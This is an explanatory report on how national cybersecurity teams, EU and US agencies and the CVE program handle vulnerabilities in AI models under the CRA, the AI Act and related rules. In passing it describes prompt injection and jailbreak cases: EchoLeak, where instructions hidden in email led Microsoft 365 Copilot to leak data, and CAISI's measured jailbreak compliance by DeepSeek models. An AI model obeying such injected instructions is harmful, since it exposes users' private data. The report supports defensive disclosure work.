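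Under the CRA, a manufacturer must tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national CSIRT may tell them itself when this is necessary and proportionate. For example, the CSIRT could warn customers that attackers are exploiting a prompt injection flaw, even if the manufacturer has no complete fix. The CSIRT could not order the manufacturer to repair the model, because separate market surveillance authorities enforce the CRA.

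Some countries' teams will receive more reports than others. A company reports to the team in the EU country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. If that country is unclear, it reports to the team in the country where it has its largest EU office. Several large US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's team could receive a large share of the reports about AI products used across the EU.

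Two details may reduce the number of early reports. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a company does not have to report exploitation that it knew about before 11 September 2026. And a company that builds another firm's component into its product must report an exploited flaw in the component only if attackers have exploited it in that company's own product. Otherwise, the company handles the flaw and reports it to the component's maker, unless the maker already knows.

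The platform opened on the day the duty began. Its first version does not record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability, although the 24-hour deadline starts at that moment, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A company could spend days testing an attack that works only some of the time before it reached that certainty.

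### The AI Act sends reports elsewhere

The EU's AI Act separately requires some AI developers to report serious incidents. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, report to a market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. National CSIRTs are not the main recipients of either kind of report.

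The AI Act's reporting duty depends on the harm that occurred, while the CRA's depends on whether an attacker exploited a flaw. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to people's health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring model that illegally ranks women below men could therefore cause a reportable incident without any attacker. A jailbreak that produces a poison recipe would normally not be a serious incident unless it led to serious harm.

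The AI Office also has much stronger powers than CSIRTs. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, from 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information about the most capable models, test them and require their makers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market.

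In the same plan, the Commission says that companies must assess and mitigate data poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection in line with the AI Act. CMS discusses prompt injection as a risk for companies with duties under the CRA. It argues that the flaw usually arises when a company integrates a model into a product, and that this company is the manufacturer. Both laws could apply to the same flaw, and the Commission has said only that it may publish guidance on how the two laws interact.

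European standards bodies are working out some of the details. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft standard for high-risk AI systems, with measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and other model flaws. It would also provide objective criteria for whether a defence is good enough, which is hard to judge when a repair only makes an attack rarer.

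A broader standard, EN 304 223, came out in late 2025 from ETSI, a European standards organisation. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, summarises its clauses on vulnerabilities:

- Organisations that develop or run AI systems must publish a clear policy for receiving vulnerability reports.
- Developers should provide security updates where possible and tell the organisations that run their systems.
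- Developers need a plan for models that they cannot easily update.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new release and test its security again.

These clauses suit model flaws well because they don't assume that a patch will always exist. But the standard is voluntary, although regulators and customers may come to expect it. The duties Woolslayer describes apply between developers, the organisations that run AI systems and the people who report flaws, and none requires a company to tell a national CERT. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and AI testing, so he has an interest in presenting the standard as a reason to buy them.

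### The United States divides the work

In June 2025, Executive Order 14306 required US defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to include AI software vulnerabilities in their existing vulnerability management processes by 1 November 2025. The order also required them to track AI incidents and share indicators of compromise, the traces that an intruder leaves behind. Other organisations can search for exact copies of a malicious file, but a jailbreak prompt is a less useful indicator because an attacker can reword it.

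The order does not require private companies to report anything. It also does not specify whether "AI software" includes a model's learned behaviour or only the code around it.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), more specific tasks. DHS was to lead a new centre for sharing information about threats to AI security and keep advising companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities. The plan also called for changing CISA's instructions for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities so that they cover AI systems and direct agencies' security chiefs to consult AI specialists, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

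CAISI is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It tests models and is the main government contact for AI companies that want to cooperate on testing. CISA helps protect federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure. It also funds the CVE program, publishes warnings and advises organisations on how to protect their systems.

This leaves a gap for jailbreaks that outsiders find. CAISI usually works with AI companies through voluntary agreements, and CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. In the Fable 5 dispute, the Commerce Department used export controls, which were not designed for handling vulnerability reports. CNAS later proposed a government process that would give CAISI a clearer role.

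Federal initiatives in 2026 have also called for an AI cybersecurity clearing house. Carnegie Mellon University describes their aim as better coordination of "AI vulnerability discovery, validation and remediation", which could mean finding flaws in AI models or using AI to find flaws in other software. In July, the university described the clearing house as not yet created and did not name an agency in charge. It expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to be able to pass reports to the clearing house.

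A clearing house for flaws that AI tools find would mostly receive ordinary bugs, which CISA already knows how to handle. A clearing house for flaws in AI models would need staff who can test a jailbreak many times, judge whether the answers are dangerous and tell rival companies about it. If the same office handled both without extra staff, jailbreaks would probably get little attention because there are so many more bugs.

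### India's powers concern incidents

Of the teams discussed here, CERT-In has the clearest legal power over private organisations. Under section 70B of India's Information Technology Act, it can demand information from companies and give them binding directions. Refusing can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison. Its 2022 directions require organisations to report incidents within six hours, and list attacks on AI and machine-learning systems among the incidents they must report.

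A company whose AI assistant leaked customers' emails after a prompt injection would therefore probably have to tell CERT-In, but a researcher who found the same flaw in a test would have no incident to report. CERT-In could still ask the company for information about the flaw, but its rules do not require the company to disclose every jailbreak it learns about.

### More flaws than the teams can check

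National teams were already short of time before they were asked to test chatbots. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 18,247 new CVE records since the start of the year, or about 174 a day. FIRST had forecast 50,000 for the whole of 2026, and Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected about 70,000. VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, new records have averaged about 385 a day since April, more than twice the earlier rate.

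NIST completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025. Even if it matched that output, it would cover only about 42% of the records that VulnCheck had counted by mid-November. NIST now adds details only to priority records, so national teams and companies that relied on those details have to find more of them on their own.

Axios reported in June 2025 that CISA had also lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, since the start of the year. In April 2026 CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that funding for the CVE program was secure, but that a DHS shutdown was complicating decisions at the agency.

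The CVE Program polled participants at its July forum on AI tools. People from 70 countries had registered. Of those who answered, 49% said they received and checked vulnerability reports, and 44% said they assigned or published CVE IDs. Many said they could not keep up the current pace for long, and some had seen ten times as many reports as before.

Automation had given limited relief. AI tools helped people write CVE records, translate messages and find the right contact. Researchers were generally positive about the tools, while the volunteers who maintain open source software reported little reduction in manual work. Obviously poor reports were becoming rarer, but a well-written false report can take longer to reject because it looks convincing.

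These answers came from people who chose to attend a forum about AI, so they may overstate the problem. The organisers treated the poll as a trial for a larger survey. Still, the complaints are consistent with the CVE counts, and a minority of participants said nothing important had changed for them.

Daniel Larson of CISA described the pressure on authorities of last resort, which assign CVE IDs when no other organisation is responsible. They may have to decide from incomplete evidence, and the suppliers who could check it are often overloaded too. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects. A jailbreak could add another difficult case to these authorities' workload if the model's maker refused to assign it an ID.

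Checking a jailbreak can take much longer than checking a typical bug. Suppose an analyst tries one 300 times on each of eight chatbots and spends a minute judging each answer. Judging all 2,400 answers would take her 40 hours, a full working week for one report. A model could do most of the reading, but Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the forum that people can manipulate the models that sort vulnerability reports. The risk is particularly relevant to jailbreak reports because they contain text designed to manipulate a model.

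AI can help more with repairing ordinary bugs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Nobody can yet fix a jailbreak by generating a few lines of code, so AI does not help in this way with model flaws.

### AI companies as partners in the CVE program

One response to the increase is for AI companies to do more of the work on flaws their models find. Cerkovnik said in April that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE program. ENISA's Johannes Clos also welcomed them as possible CNAs. He would have preferred the makers of powerful models to disclose what the models could do before releasing them.

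The CVE Program has since designed a six-month pilot that lets leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to flaws they find in other organisations' software. A company must have a person check each flaw, look for duplicates and provide evidence that others can reproduce. If the software's supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the AI company may not assign the ID. Otherwise, the AI company must contact the supplier and may assign an ID after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

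The pilot could reduce the work for CISA and other coordinators if the companies' reports are good. The companies should propose a fix where possible and answer suppliers' reasonable questions. The program also encourages them to use their models to complete an SSVC analysis, so that other organisations know how urgent the flaw is. After six months, the program will review the results and decide whether to continue.

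The pilot does little for flaws in the AI companies' own models. Participants have to identify the affected product by a code repository or a download and, where they can, list its released versions. This works for an open source library, but a hosted chatbot usually has no repository or download to list. A company could therefore report bugs in other people's software very efficiently while jailbreaks of its own chatbot stayed off the CVE list.

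### ENISA's growing role

ENISA has taken on several jobs that used to depend mainly on organisations in the United States. ENISA's *Another step forward towards responsible vulnerability disclosure in Europe* announced that the agency could assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities that EU CSIRTs discover or receive. ENISA later became a CVE Root and now also runs the platform for CRA reports.

Carvalho argues that the CVE program is too important to depend heavily on one organisation or source of funding. He wants to keep a shared list of CVE IDs but divide more of the work among trusted organisations. ENISA is working with EU countries on ways to add details to vulnerability records, which could replace some of the work NIST no longer does.

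This gives European teams another way to get a CVE ID for a flaw in an AI product. If a researcher reported a prompt injection flaw to a national CSIRT and the product's maker was not a CNA, ENISA could assign the ID. If the maker was a CNA and the flaw fell within its scope, the maker would normally have the first claim to assign it. ENISA's role therefore helps most with small AI suppliers, and much less with jailbreaks of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

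ENISA also has many new tasks. In the July action plan, the Commission wants it to prepare its database and reporting platform to handle flaws that AI tools find, publish guidance on AI-powered threats, help build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, and run a campaign to repair important open source software. None of these tasks is to coordinate jailbreak reports. ENISA could add that work, but it would compete with several projects due by the end of 2026.

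### Leaving model behaviour to AI institutes

Given this workload, national teams could leave model behaviour to government AI institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Their staff know how to test models and often have working relationships with developers. The national teams could then concentrate on software that organisations need to patch.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek supports this division. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested. CAISI also found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI named the models and measured success rates, which CERT/CC's jailbreak notes did not do. An organisation choosing between models could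 use these results even though there was no patch to install.

However, CAISI planned the evaluation as a comparison and was not responding to a researcher who had found a new jailbreak. A researcher with an urgent report would need someone to answer her, contact every affected company and agree with her on when to publish, which national teams and CERT/CC do routinely. The US government was also promoting American AI while comparing a Chinese company with American ones, so customers would benefit from tests by other countries' institutes as well.

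Europe would have trouble dividing the work this way soon. The Commission wrote in July that most leading organisations that test AI models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans to support a European evaluation centre in 2027. The AI Office can already use its legal powers, but because it supervises companies, it may not be a good place for researchers to send hundreds of jailbreaks.

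### Flaws that cross the line

The main objection to dividing the work is that some flaws involve both the model and the software around it. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers steal information through Microsoft 365 Copilot. An institute that tested only the model could measure how often it followed instructions hidden in an email, but to see the theft it would also have to test Copilot with access to a company's messages and files. A national team might recognise the danger to the company's data but be unable to tell whether other assistants based on the same model had the same weakness.

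Microsoft owned the product and could change the service, so EchoLeak received a CVE ID and a fix. If attackers used the same kind of flaw in an assistant that people reached only through a browser, its maker might have no duty to report it under the CRA, and the theft of some emails might not be serious enough to require a report under the AI Act. The company that lost the emails might have to report a data breach under privacy law, but that report would concern the stolen data and might never reach other customers of the assistant.

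Researchers can't always tell which office should receive a report of a flaw. Someone who sees an assistant leak a document may not know whether the model failed to follow its instructions or the software gave it the wrong permissions. If each office accepts only its own kind of flaw, that person may have to report it twice, or may give up after one office rejects the report.

Dividing the testing but sharing the first review would be better. Carnegie Mellon already does this on a small scale with the reports that FLARE-AI passes to CERT/CC, so the researcher does not have to diagnose the flaw herself.

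National teams could copy this without hiring many AI specialists. They could take the report, warn organisations that might be affected and pass the repeated testing to an AI institute. They would still need someone to read each report on the day it arrived. In the EU, a CSIRT under pressure may lawfully handle every compulsory notification before a voluntary report about a jailbreak.
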